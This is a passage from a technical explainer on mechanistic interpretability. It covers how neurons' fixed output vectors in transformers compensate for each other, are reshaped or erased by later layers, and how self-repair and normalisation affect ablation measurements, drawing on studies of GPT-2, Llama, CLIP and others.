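Neurons can also compensate for each other without subtracting anything. In the arithmetic circuit that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B, different neurons promote different groups of numbers, and the right answer scores highest because the groups overlap on it. Groups like these distinguish the answer more easily from distant numbers than from nearby ones.

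Suppose 12 neurons fire for "226 − 68 =" and each adds 0.5 to the logit of every number in a fixed group. The right answer, 158, is in all 12 groups, so its logit rises by 6. The logit of a number in three of the groups rises by 1.5, so the odds of 158 over that number rise by a factor of 90. But 159 falls into nearly every range that contains 158. If it is in ten of the groups, the odds of 158 over 159 rise by a factor of only 2.7. More neurons that promote ranges would do little to separate the two. Separating neighbours requires neurons with a different pattern, such as ones that promote even numbers.

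In the circuit around these neurons, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, and the MLP layers in the second half of the network build up the answer there. Nikankin and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read the right answer from the model's internal state. The classifiers succeeded only at the last position and only from layer 16 onwards.

When the researchers held every component outside the circuit at its average output, the circuit retained 96% of the model's performance by their measure, which compares the right answer's logit with the highest logit. That circuit included whole MLP layers. The researchers then selected 200 neurons per layer, or 3,200 for each arithmetic operation. Such neurons appear gradually during training and already explain most of the model's accuracy early on, so they don't seem to replace an earlier method.

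### The greater-than circuit in GPT-2

In an older circuit, one group of components outweighs the direct effect of another. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible continuation is any two-digit number above 32. Their score was the total probability of later years minus that of the start year and earlier years. GPT-2 small scored 81.7% on average.

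Seven attention heads attend to "32" and carry it to the end of the sentence. Hanna and colleagues multiplied the heads' outputs by the unembedding and found that they promote the start year more than any other token in the vocabulary. This prediction is wrong, because the war should end after 1732, but the output is useful because it gives the MLP layers the start year, which they need.

Layers 9 and 10 (numbered from 0 to 11) promote the years above the start year. Layer 11 promotes roughly the first 50 years after it, which fits the fact that few wars last longer. These effects add up in the logits, and the later years end up with higher logits than the start year.

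The cut-off moves with the start year even though every neuron's output vector is fixed. To see how this is possible, imagine one neuron that promotes all the numbers from 30 to 99 and others that each suppress the numbers up to some limit. For 1732, the first neuron fires together with one that suppresses everything up to 32. For 1747, the first stays active and a different neuron suppresses everything up to 47. (These neurons are invented. The measured patterns belong to whole layers of 3,072 neurons.)

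To test the circuit, Hanna and colleagues gave the real start year only to the circuit's connections and gave the rest of the model a sentence with the start year 01. The score was 72.7%, which is 89.5% of the original score. In the reverse test, where only the circuit received the year 01, the score fell to −36.6%. The circuit is therefore nearly sufficient, and also necessary, for this type of sentence.

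### Interference that other paths outweigh

The same kind of compensation occurs in ordinary text as well as in unusual tasks like counting and comparing numbers. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines a one-layer transformer that correctly predicts "E" after "ACETYLCHOLIN". Three paths contribute to the logits: the direct path from the current token "IN", the attention layer and the MLP layer. Each path gives its highest score to a different wrong token: " Mrs" for the direct path, "ely" for attention and "ATION" for the MLP. The model predicts "E" because it is the only token that scores fairly high on all three paths.

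The largest connection from the token "IN" to any logit promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so any effect the connection has is harmful. But other paths lower the "utions" logit so much that this connection influences the final probabilities about a thousand times less than the most influential connections from "IN" do. This leaves little training pressure to remove it.

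To find out how common such connections are, the researchers replaced the MLP with a transcoder and wrote out every connection between tokens, positions, features and logits. This expanded the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million connections. Deleting the 70% of connections with the least influence on the output raised the loss by only 0.01, while deleting 85% raised it by 0.1.

A connection's size did not reliably indicate its importance. Helpful and harmful connections occurred at every size, though the most influential were overwhelmingly helpful. A high score in a vocabulary projection may be interference of this kind, which can't be identified from the list alone. However, the units here are tokens and transcoder features, and the model has no normalisation layers, so the percentages may not apply to the neurons of a large model.

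### Divided labour in GPT-2's last MLP layer

Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, describes neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small that appear to divide the work between them. He names 27 of its 3,072 neurons. Seven of these fire on most tokens, between 79% and 91% of them, and he calls them consensus neurons. The other 20 form three groups, which he describes on the 11.3% of tokens where one of them, neuron 2123, has a high activation:

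| Group | Neurons | What they do | Share of the layer's output size on these tokens | Change in perplexity when set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 5 | Promote "the", "in", "and", "a" and the comma | 54% | +0.2% |
| Differentiators | 10 | Suppress wrong candidates, repair words split into fragments | 23% | +1.3% |
| Specialists | 5 | Respond to paragraph and clause boundaries | 4% | −0.3% |
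| All three groups | 20 | | | +2.1% |

The neurons with the largest writes matter much less than those that suppress wrong candidates. Removing all 20 neurons together does more damage (2.1%) than the sum of the damage from removing each of the three groups alone (1.2%), which suggests that the groups partly compensate for each other.

The prompt "In 1969, astronauts landed on the" illustrates how groups of neurons could correct for each other. Before the last MLP layer, the model's leading prediction is "moon". Adding the core neurons' output shifts the prediction towards "the", adding the differentiators' output suppresses some wrong candidates, and adding the remaining neurons' output brings "moon" back. Balogh saw this pattern in 10 of 12 prompts. However, he chose the order in which to add the groups. All the neurons in a layer add their outputs at the same time, and a different order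 would produce different intermediate predictions.

The push towards common words helps in some contexts and does harm in others. Removing the core neurons raises perplexity by 2.4% where few consensus neurons fire, but lowers it by 0.4% where most of them do. The whole layer likewise raises the correct token's probability by an average of 19 percentage points when none of the seven consensus neurons fires, but lowers it by 2 points when all seven fire. The layer can't switch itself off, and its neurons' fixed outputs still reach the logits when the prediction is already good.

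The drawback is clearest on factual prompts. Balogh zeroed the 20 neurons in this layer that an earlier method would label as storing a given fact. The probability of the correct answer rose in 17 of 20 prompts, and the average change across all 20 was an increase of 8 points. Many of these neurons were among his 27, and they push towards common words, which are seldom the answer to a factual question.

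Balogh presents the 27 neurons as a readable program with an "exception handler", but calls the program diagnostic rather than causal. Neuron 2123 is supposed to indicate which branch is active, yet setting it to zero changes perplexity by less than 0.1%. Most of the named neurons also fire about as often when neuron 2123 is active as they do in general, which gives little sign that the group switches on for exceptions. Neuron 2123's output vector has a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the average direction of the consensus neurons, so the two supposed branches promote much the same words.

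The evidence that the neurons divide labour is better than the evidence that they run a program. It comes from one small model from 2019, tested on Wikipedia articles alone. The other 3,040 or so neurons in the layer have no individual description, and Balogh found no comparable structure in the other eleven layers.

### How many neurons does one behaviour need?

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, such as the preference for "are" over "is" after "The parents". About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce this preference almost perfectly. This suggests that not every neuron needs many others to cancel its unwanted outputs, since even a simple behaviour would otherwise depend on a very large set of neurons.

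The method starts from pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. It scores each neuron by multiplying the change in its activation between the two sentences by an estimate of how strongly that activation affects the logit difference between the two verb forms. The estimate comes from RelP, which replaces each non-linear step with a linear one that gives the same result on the given input. The neurons with the highest scores form the circuit, and a neuron that appears at two token positions counts twice.

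The test then sets every neuron outside the circuit to its average activation. Let *D* be the resulting logit difference, *D*₀ the difference when all neurons are at their averages, and *D*₁ the difference in the intact model. Then

faithfulness = (*D* − *D*₀) / (*D*₁ − *D*₀)

A value of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model. A second score, completeness, uses the same formula but sets the circuit's own neurons to their averages and leaves the rest unchanged, so it should be close to 0. With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons came close to the ideal on both scores.

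Earlier studies concluded that neurons were a poor basis for circuits, partly because they used the 4,096 coordinates of an MLP layer's output as units. Each coordinate mixes contributions from every neuron in the layer, and circuits built from these coordinates were about 100 times larger than circuits built from neuron activations. The activation circuits were as small as those built from the features of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to represent a layer's state using a few directions from a very large set. Researchers had expected these features to need much less correction than neurons, so the similar circuit sizes are evidence that heavy mutual correction isn't necessary for this behaviour.

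This evidence is weaker than it seems from the number 200, because the test can't detect two kinds of correction. Neurons outside the circuit keep their average activations, so any correction that is the same in every sentence stays in place. The score also measures only the difference between two verb forms. If a neuron raises "are" and a thousand irrelevant tokens by the same amount, its effect on the irrelevant tokens doesn't change the score, whether or not other neurons have to push those tokens back down.

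The neurons seem to interact more than their number alone suggests. When Arora and colleagues started with 1,000 neurons and deleted connections between them, they had to keep about 100,000 connections, an average of 100 per neuron, to stay above 80% faithfulness.

The size of the circuit probably also depends on the number of possible answers. Choosing between "is" and "are" took about 200 neurons, while Nikankin and colleagues kept 3,200 for each arithmetic operation, which has up to 1,001 possible answers. The methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but when a task has more candidate answers, each neuron can promote more wrong tokens.

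For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high scores in the instruction-tuned version of the same model. They sorted 23 of these by hand into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing any one of the groups changed the model's top answer, except the group for the general concept of a state. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capitals of other states.

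Some single neurons also had a large effect. Across 50 such questions, changing the activation of one neuron in layer 23 usually switched the top answer from the capital to the name of the state. Such a neuron can determine which of two answers ranks first when other components have already made both likely. But the neurons in a group don't always match its name closely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, according to its automatic description, so other components must distinguish the two cities.

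### What the theory says about a whole layer

Mathematicians have studied how far this kind of sharing can go for Boolean features, which are either present or absent. Their results usually concern the simplest useful computation, the AND of two features, which is 1 only when both are present. One ReLU neuron computes it as ReLU(*x₁* + *x₂* − 1). With *m* features there are *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs, so a layer with one neuron per pair would need nearly half a million neurons for 1,000 features.

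*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) shows that far fewer neurons are enough if only a few features are present at a time. In its construction, each neuron reads a random subset of the features and fires when at least two of them are present. A single neuron's activation doesn't identify which two, so to check for a particular pair, one averages the activations of all the neurons whose subsets contain both features.

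Suppose there are 1,000 features and 16,000 neurons, and each neuron reads each feature with a probability of 5%. A typical neuron then reads 50 features, which form 1,225 pairs, and about 16,000 × 0.05² = 40 neurons read both features of any given pair. If those two features are present and no others are, all 40 neurons fire at 1, so their average activation is 1. If only one of the two is present, together with a third feature, only the neurons that also read the third feature fire. These are about 2 of the 40, so the average is 0.05 instead of the correct 0. By the theorem, the error is below any chosen limit for every pair when *m* is large enough.

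To apply the construction to output vectors, suppose the layer should write a separate direction for each pair. Each neuron's output vector is then a blend of about 1,225 directions, and if these are orthogonal, its cosine with any one of them is only about 0.03. But when a pair is present, 40 neurons fire, and their output vectors all include that pair's direction, while their other directions mostly differ. The unwanted writes may add up to more than the wanted one, but they are spread over so many directions that a component reading any one of them usually picks up very little.

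In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) also establish a limit that no construction can beat. They consider a layer that must compute a given list of *m′* pairs, with both its inputs and its outputs packed into fewer dimensions than there are features.

| Result | What the network computes | Neurons per layer | Features present at once |
|---|---|---|---|
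| Hänni and colleagues, each feature has its own input | All pairs of *m* features | Grows only as a power of log *m* | A fixed maximum |
| Hänni and colleagues, inputs in superposition | All pairs of *m* features | About √*m*, times powers of log *m* | A fixed maximum |
| Hänni and colleagues, many layers | A sequence of logical steps on *m* features | About *m*^(2/3), times powers of log *m* | A maximum *s* at every step; width grows with *s*² |
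| Adler and Shavit, construction | Any chosen list of *m′* pairs | At most a constant times √*m′* · log *m′* | A fixed maximum, two in the main proof |
| Adler and Shavit, lower bound | Any chosen list of *m′* pairs | At least a constant times √(*m′* log *m′*) | Holds even for two |

The many-layer result needs more neurons because small errors grow from step to step. Hänni and colleagues insert an extra layer after each step to shrink these errors.

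The lower bound comes from counting. A network whose weights hold *P* bits has at most 2^*P* states, so it can implement at most 2^*P* different lists of pairs. With 10,000 features, there are about 50 million pairs, and specifying one takes about 26 bits. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 4.7 million weights, not counting biases. If each held 5 usable bits (an invented figure), the layer could store about 24 million bits, enough to specify roughly 900,000 pairs, or 300 per neuron. In general, if a layer has *n* neurons and about *n*² weights, the number of features it can compute grows no faster than *n*²/log *n*.

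The first two results by Hänni and colleagues don't break this limit, because they compute every possible pair and the weights don't have to specify which ones. The researchers also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes all the pairs readable, so being able to read a feature from a layer is poor evidence that the model uses it.

These bounds are based on the information in all of a layer's weights, so they don't limit any single output vector. The figure of 300 pairs per neuron is just the total number of pairs divided by the number of neurons. In the example with 16,000 neurons, that ratio is about 31, but each neuron contributes to 1,225 pairs and no pair belongs to just one neuron. The bounds would also allow some neurons to serve a single pair and others to serve thousands.

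These constructions also depend heavily on sparsity, meaning that few features are present at once. When up to *v* features can be present at once, the number of neurons in Adler and Shavit's construction grows by a factor of about *v* · 2^*v*, ignoring a logarithmic term. This factor is 8 for two features but more than 10,000 for ten. Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse.

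## How later layers change the effect of the written vector

Later heads and neurons read a neuron's output vector together with everything else in the residual stream, so the same write can have different effects in different texts, or no effect in some. This gives a fixed output vector more uses than its token list suggests, but also makes the neuron's effect harder to measure.

### Direct and indirect effects

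McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define a component's effects by what happens when a researcher changes its output in a running model:

- The total effect is the change in a logit when everything after the component can respond.
- The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps its original output.
- The indirect effect is the change when the component itself keeps its original output but the later ones behave as if it had changed.

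Holding the final normalisation fixed makes the logits a sum of contributions, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect.

A neuron's direct effect always changes the logits in the same ratios, but its indirect effect can change them in different ratios. Neurons in the last MLP layer have no indirect effect, since no head or MLP follows them. A neuron that fires at an earlier token position has only an indirect effect on the current prediction, because attention has to carry its output to the last position.

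Later heads and neurons can respond to a written vector in several ways:

| What happens to the written vector | What later layers receive | How the context matters |
|---|---|---|
| A later neuron reads it by a dot product | A multiple of the later neuron's own output vector | The rest of the stream helps determine whether the later neuron fires |
| An attention head carries it to the same or another position | The vector after a fixed linear map, scaled by the attention weight | The attention weight depends on the text |
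| It changes where an attention head attends | Information from the newly attended positions | That information differs between texts |
| A later component writes its opposite | Less of the original vector | The later component may be active only in some texts |

The effect of a neuron's output vector varies most when the vector changes where a later attention head attends. For example, if the vector makes a copying head attend to the subject of the sentence, it promotes "Mary" in one text and "John" in another, although it contains neither name. The effect varies least when a head only carries the vector through a linear map, because each head turns multiples of one vector into multiples of one other vector.

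### A later neuron with a threshold

Even if the "press" neuron only records the current word, later neurons could turn this record into two different predictions. In an invented example, the neuron writes 2 units along a "press" direction in both "post-match press" and "able to press", which directly adds 1 to the logits of both "conference" and "button". Attention heads have also written 2 units along a "sports" direction in the first text and 2 units along a "games" direction in the second.

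Two ReLU neurons in a later layer read these directions:

- The conference neuron has the activation ReLU(press + sports − 3) and adds 4 to the logit of "conference" per unit of activation.
- The button neuron has the activation ReLU(press + games − 3) and adds 4 to the logit of "button" per unit of activation.

| Text | Conference neuron | Button neuron | Total added to "conference" | Total added to "button" |
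|---|---|---|---|---|
| "post-match press" | 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 | 2 + 0 − 3 < 0, so 0 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 |
| "able to press" | 2 + 0 − 3 < 0, so 0 | 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 | 1 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| Sports text without "press" | 0 + 2 − 3 < 0, so 0 | 0 + 0 − 3 < 0, so 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither the word nor the topic alone passes either later neuron's threshold. When both are present, one of these neurons fires and multiplies the odds of the right word over the other by exp(4), or about 55. The "press" neuron has the same direct effect in both texts, but its total effect favours "conference" in one and "button" in the other.

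The threshold works only if the amounts stay within certain limits. If the "press" neuron wrote 4 units in "able to press", the conference neuron would fire there too, because 4 + 0 − 3 = 1. A strong "press" signal alone can produce the same activation in the conference neuron as a moderate one accompanied by a sports topic.

In a gated MLP, the context can reverse the indirect effect. Suppose a later neuron's gate vector reads the "press" direction and its up vector reads the topic. With SiLU, a gate reading of 2 becomes about 1.76. If the up reading is 1 in one text and −1 in another, the neuron's activation is about 1.76 in the first and −1.76 in the second. The same write therefore makes the neuron promote a set of tokens in one text and suppress them in the other.

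Gating doesn't remove the limit on output vectors, since each later neuron also has a fixed output vector. The toy model needs two extra neurons to make two predictions, so sharing the "press" neuron saves little. Sharing saves more when the shared result, such as the sum of two numbers, takes many neurons to compute. The model can then compute it once, and later neurons can use it for different purposes. The neurons that compute the sum serve several sub-tasks if we count final predictions, but only one if we count what those neurons have to write.

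Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports this kind of reuse in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One learned transcoder feature is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. It is active for "36+59=", but also when the model predicts the publication year in a journal citation, where no sum is written. The feature's output is fixed, so the example supports the idea that one fixed vector can be useful in very different texts. But a transcoder feature is not a neuron, so the example doesn't show that any individual neuron works this way.

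### What attention carries to the output in CLIP

CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with texts, can be used to test how much attention reshapes a neuron's output. It processes images with a transformer that treats image patches as tokens. An extra "class token" collects information from the patches, and its final vector represents the image in a space that CLIP also uses for texts. The MLP layers' direct effects on this vector hardly vary between images, so their neurons matter mainly through later layers.

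Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, isolated one of these routes, from a neuron through each later attention head and then straight to the output. They call this the neuron's second-order effect. For an output vector *w*, it is the sum over all later heads *h* and positions *i* of

(activation at position *i* × attention weight of head *h* on position *i*) × (*P Mₕ w*)

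Here *Mₕ* is the fixed matrix through which head *h* passes information, and *P* is the fixed projection into the space of images and texts. Only the terms in the first bracket depend on the image, so each later head contributes a multiple of one fixed vector.

The main experiments used a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Layers are numbered from 0, so a neuron in layer 9 has two attention layers after it, with 24 heads in total. Its second-order effect is a mixture of 24 fixed vectors, one per head, and can vary in at most 24 independent directions. If it varied equally in all of them, each would account for about 4% of the variance. Gandelsman and colleagues found that the direction with the most variance accounted for 48.2%.

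Replacing each neuron's second-order effect with a multiple of one direction plus a constant, across a whole layer, hardly changed the model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification. Each neuron had a significant second-order effect on fewer than 2% of images. Attention therefore seems to carry a neuron's output to the final representation without changing it much.

This is evidence against strong reshaping by attention, but not by later layers as a whole. The second-order effect leaves out later neurons and any change in where the heads attend, which are the routes that depend most on context. Gandelsman and colleagues also replaced the neurons' activations with their averages and recomputed the later layers. The main direction then accounted for only 11.0% of the variance in the change to the output. (They call this change the indirect effect, though by the definitions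 above it is the total effect. The two are close in CLIP because the direct effects hardly vary.) Some of the extra variation may come from later layers compensating for the replaced activations rather than from normal processing.

The unwanted part of a neuron's output can also pass through the later layers and change the model's answer. One neuron's main direction pointed towards both "yacht" and "cabriolet", and its strongest effects occurred on pictures of boats and cars. To exploit such combinations, Gandelsman and colleagues listed words that shared neurons with a class such as "deer", then generated pictures that combined objects from the list with a different class. Depending on the pair of classes, between 5 and 23 of 100 pictures led CLIP to choose the wrong class, though the pictures contained unusual combinations of objects. With randomly chosen neurons, the attack almost never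 worked.

### The same push in different tasks

A more direct test for context dependence is to add the same vector in two contexts and compare how later components respond. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, did this with attention heads. Their prompts described a small diagram by stating whether each of the arrows A→B, B→C and A→C was present. For the same diagram, one instruction asked whether A→B and B→C were both present, forming a path, and the other asked whether the direct arrow A→C was present.

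In each of five models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, they selected three heads, called H1 to H3 in order of depth, and one later point in the residual stream. They pushed a head's output along a fixed direction at the last token position, by two standard deviations of its normal variation, and then did the same in the opposite direction. All later layers could respond. The table shows how far each later site moved along its own fixed direction when they pushed H1 in Falcon-H1-1.5B, in standard deviations per standard deviation of push:

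| Later site | Question about the path | Question about the direct arrow |
|---|---|---|
| H2 | −0.0145 | 0.0010 |
| H3 | 0.0107 | 0.0238 |
| Residual stream | 0.0446 | 0.0346 |

When the question changed, H3's response more than doubled and H2's almost disappeared. But even the largest of these responses is less than a twentieth of a standard deviation, so the changes are small in absolute terms.

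Another experiment is closer to the toy example with thresholds. Mohapatra and Bassett fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B on questions about such diagrams, then asked whether two arrows, A→C and B→C, were both present. Suppose B→C is absent. If A→C is present, adding B→C would change the answer from "false" to "true". If A→C is absent, the answer is "false" with or without B→C. They computed how H2's output changes when B→C appears, added that change to H2's output both with and without A→C present, and measured H3's response. They also repeated the test with the arrows' roles swapped.

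When the tested arrow mattered, the mean squared response was 1.40 times as large in Gemma and 1.53 times as large in Qwen. These ratios correspond to increases in length of about 18% and 24%. Both 95% confidence intervals exclude a ratio of 1. The context therefore changed the response moderately and did not switch it on or off.

The result also differs between Gemma and Qwen. Mohapatra and Bassett compared the push with scrambled pushes of the same length, to check whether the context simply made H3 more sensitive to everything. With this correction, the difference in squared response in Gemma was 0.032 for B→C but −0.005 for A→C, a small effect in the wrong direction. In Qwen, both differences were positive, at 0.029 and 0.017.

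Mohapatra and Bassett also changed the task without changing the prompt. In the original Gemma and Qwen models, adding a vector to the residual stream before layer 12 made the model answer about a different arrow from the one the prompt asked about. This switched the answer on all 512 prompts where the questions about the two arrows had opposite answers. For each prompt, they then estimated two linear maps from changes in H2 to changes in H3, one with the added vector and one without it, and used these maps to predict how H3 would respond to a separate change in H2.

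In Gemma, the map for the current task had 53.6% less squared error than the average of the two maps, but in Qwen it had only 5.0% less. Compared with predicting no response, the map for the current task removed about 82% of the error in Gemma and 19% in Qwen. Both maps therefore miss most of H3's response in Qwen, so the small improvement there is weak evidence about how much the task matters.

None of these experiments changed a neuron's activation, but they are still relevant to neurons because later layers receive only the residual stream. A given vector therefore has the same effect whether it comes from a head or from a neuron in the same layer, though a typical neuron's write may differ from a head's in size and direction. Each selected head also explains little of the answer on its own. After switching the task, Mohapatra and Bassett restored H2 or H3 to its original output, which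 undid less than 2% of the switch's effect on the answer.

Mohapatra and Bassett's findings are consistent with those from CLIP. Gandelsman and colleagues found nearly constant directions when they followed only the information that attention heads carry. Mohapatra and Bassett also let later neurons and attention patterns change in response, and the effects of the same vector then varied with the task.

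### Layers that undo part of the previous layer's output

In many models, later layers also remove part of what earlier ones write. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the outputs of different layers on about 100,000 tokens of text. In the Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 families, the outputs of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, mostly in the first two thirds of the network. If both outputs were equally long, the next layer would cancel about a fifth of the previous layer's output. Layers further apart did not show this opposition, and neither did neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and Phi.

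A layer responds to the previous layer's output itself, not just to the text both are processing. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and when they reduced the output, the opposition weakened roughly in proportion. This opposition develops during training; in OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5% of pretraining and began to appear after 21%.

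A layer that removes part of the previous layer's output does so only along some directions, and it amplifies the output along others. Patrawala and colleagues measured this with the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a layer responds to small changes in its input on a particular token. They split the previous layer's output into directions and examined the fifty largest, which together covered at least 15% of its variance. The next layer's responses along these directions clustered around −1, which cancels the previous layer's output, and +0.5, which increases it by half. For neighbouring layers without the pattern, the responses clustered around zero.

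A neuron's fixed output vector could have different effects in different texts if later layers remove different parts of it. Suppose a neuron writes A + B. If the next layer removes B in one text and A in another, the layers after it receive only A in the first text and only B in the second. Patrawala and colleagues propose a similar account, "propose and reject", in which one layer writes several candidates and the next removes the unsuitable ones. At "202" in "1,808,202", for example, one layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove all but "million".

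They did not test this account directly. It fits their observation that the opposition is more common on numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends on the surrounding text, than on words such as "sustainability". The account would require the next layer to remove different parts of the same vector in different texts, and an average over many tokens can't show that. MLPs seem to do most of the removal, since their outputs oppose those of both the previous MLP and the attention layers before them. But the measurements are of whole layers, so they don't identify which neurons are responsible.

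### Erasure neurons

Kearney (2023), in *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, describes individual neurons that could do this work. He compared the output vectors of neurons in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-J with the input weights of neurons throughout each model. He expected the best matches to be in the next few layers, where one neuron could pass information to another. Instead, they were usually in the same layer, and many neurons' output vectors lay along the same line as their own input weights. If a neuron writes roughly the opposite of what it reads, he calls it an erasure neuron. If it writes more of the same, he calls it a preserve neuron. (Gerstner and Schütze later described similar types in gated models as depletion and enrichment.)

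Suppose an erasure neuron reads a direction *d* of length 1 and has the output vector −0.8*d*. If the stream contains 2 units of *d*, the neuron's activation is about 2, so it subtracts 1.6 and leaves 0.4. With GELU, the same neuron would leave −2 units nearly unchanged. An earlier neuron that writes along *d* has its full effect on the layers before the erasure neuron but much less effect on the layers after it.

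Kearney examined a few such neurons in layer 1 of GPT-2. After he added an erasure neuron's output to the stream, the values along the neuron's input direction were less spread out, closer to zero and less correlated with the original values. Preserve neurons had the opposite effect, spreading the values out and often splitting them into two groups. When he left a preserve neuron out of the layer's output, the correlation between the layer's input and output along that direction vanished or reversed.

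Kearney suggests that erasure neurons clear information the model no longer needs, and that preserve neurons protect important information from interference. The measurements fit this explanation, but they cover only a few neurons and don't show whether removing the information improves the model's predictions. Kearney found erasure neurons in GPT-2, and Patrawala and colleagues saw no opposition between neighbouring layers in the same model family. So a model can contain erasure neurons without whole layers opposing each other. Perhaps preserve neurons balance them, or there are too few of them to have much effect on a whole layer's output.

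### What removing a component measures

Setting a neuron's activation to zero, or to its value from another text, measures its total effect, which can be small for very different reasons. In the table, a component adds 10 to the logit of the right answer:

| | Added in the intact model | Added after removal | Drop in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later response | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| A later neuron erases part of the write | 10 − 7 = 3 | 0 | 3 |
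| A backup takes over after removal | 10 | 7 | 3 |

The drop of 3 accurately measures the component's net effect in the case of erasure, because the component and the later response to it together raise the logit by only 3 in the intact model. It understates the component's effect when there is a backup, because the component contributes 10 and the backup does nothing until the component is removed. An experiment that measures only the drop can't distinguish the two cases. Researchers call both "self-repair", because the logit falls by less than the direct effect would suggest.

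McGrath and colleagues found that later layers can partly compensate for a change in an earlier layer's output. They tested a 7-billion-weight model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced one layer's output at a time with its output on other prompts. When they replaced the output of a middle layer, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, and some MLP layers that normally lowered the leading token's logit lowered it less. When the replaced layer was later in the network, more of the compensation came from MLPs lowering the logit less, and at layer 23 of 32 this accounted for almost all of it.

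Some language models are trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and could teach it to compensate for missing parts. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so dropout can't explain why it compensates.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same kind of compensation on ordinary text when they replaced the output of a single attention head. They define self-repair as the part of the head's direct effect that doesn't show up as a drop in the final logit. If replacing the output of a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair was common in later layers of several model families, but it was incomplete and very noisy. For the same head, it could be almost absent on one token and so strong on another that replacing the head's output raised the correct token's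 logit.

One explanation for backup heads resembles gating. Some later heads may perform a task only if the residual stream still indicates that it needs doing. The output of an earlier head that has already done the task would keep these later heads from acting, and they would take over if the earlier head were missing. This explanation is speculative, and the evidence for it is mixed.

Much of the erasure comes from a few neurons at a time. Rushing and Nanda replaced a chosen head on the tokens where it had its largest direct effects and measured how each neuron in the last MLP layer responded. In Llama-7B, the neuron with the strongest response made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases, although the layer has 11,008 neurons. These neurons typically lowered the correct token's logit, and lowered it less when the head was replaced.

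Different neurons responded on different texts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the layer changed their effect slightly and that most of these changes cancelled out. A few neurons can therefore account for most of the net compensation even if many others also respond.

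The final normalisation causes some self-repair without any later head or neuron responding. It divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a component usually makes the stream smaller, so the remaining components are divided by a smaller number and have more effect on the logits. Rushing and Nanda observed this in isolation in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where the attention heads and the MLP work in parallel, so no head or neuron can respond to another. When they set a head's output to zero there, the right token's logit sometimes rose, even though the head's direct effect on it was positive.

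Rushing and Nanda put the share due to LayerNorm at around 30%, but they describe it in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and in another as a share of the self-repair. For a head with a direct effect of 1 and self-repair of 0.5, LayerNorm's contribution would be 0.3 by the first description and 0.15 by the second. They treat the figure for direct effect as a rough indication because the underlying ratios are so noisy.

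Both studies removed heads or layers, so the amount of self-repair after removing one neuron could be quite different. The closest evidence for neurons comes from CLIP. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the activations of all neurons in layer 9 with their averages, ImageNet accuracy was 52.3%. When they replaced only the neurons' second-order effects, without letting later layers respond, accuracy was 29.6%. Without compensation, changing everything the neurons do should have been at least as harmful as changing one part of it. They attribute the difference to self-repair, although this experiment also changed a whole layer at once.

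A small drop in performance after removing a neuron is weak evidence that the neuron is unimportant, because later layers can compensate. This may partly explain why *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* reported little effect from removing the non-universal neurons. Balogh's results for GPT-2's last MLP layer are easier to interpret, since only the final normalisation can respond to a change there.

Comparing the total effect with the direct effect shows how much later components change the outcome. Distinguishing erasure from a backup also requires looking at the later components in the intact model, because an erasing neuron is already lowering the logit there, while a backup is inactive. Rushing and Nanda recommend holding the normalisation fixed during such tests, or at least avoiding zero as the replacement value, because zero changes the size of the residual stream the most. A neuron that may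 serve several sub-tasks needs a separate comparison for each one, since later layers may use its output in one context and erase it in another.

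## What the normalisation layers do to a neuron's effect on the output

The logit calculations so far mostly leave out the final normalisation, which divides the whole residual stream by a measure of its size. This division can strengthen or weaken a neuron's effect on all the tokens in its list and make the model more or less confident, but it can't change which tokens the neuron favours. A few neurons affect the prediction almost entirely through this division.

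### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm. It subtracts the mean of a vector's *d* coordinates from each coordinate and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight and adds a learned constant:

*LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − mean(x)) / √(variance(x) + ε) + β*

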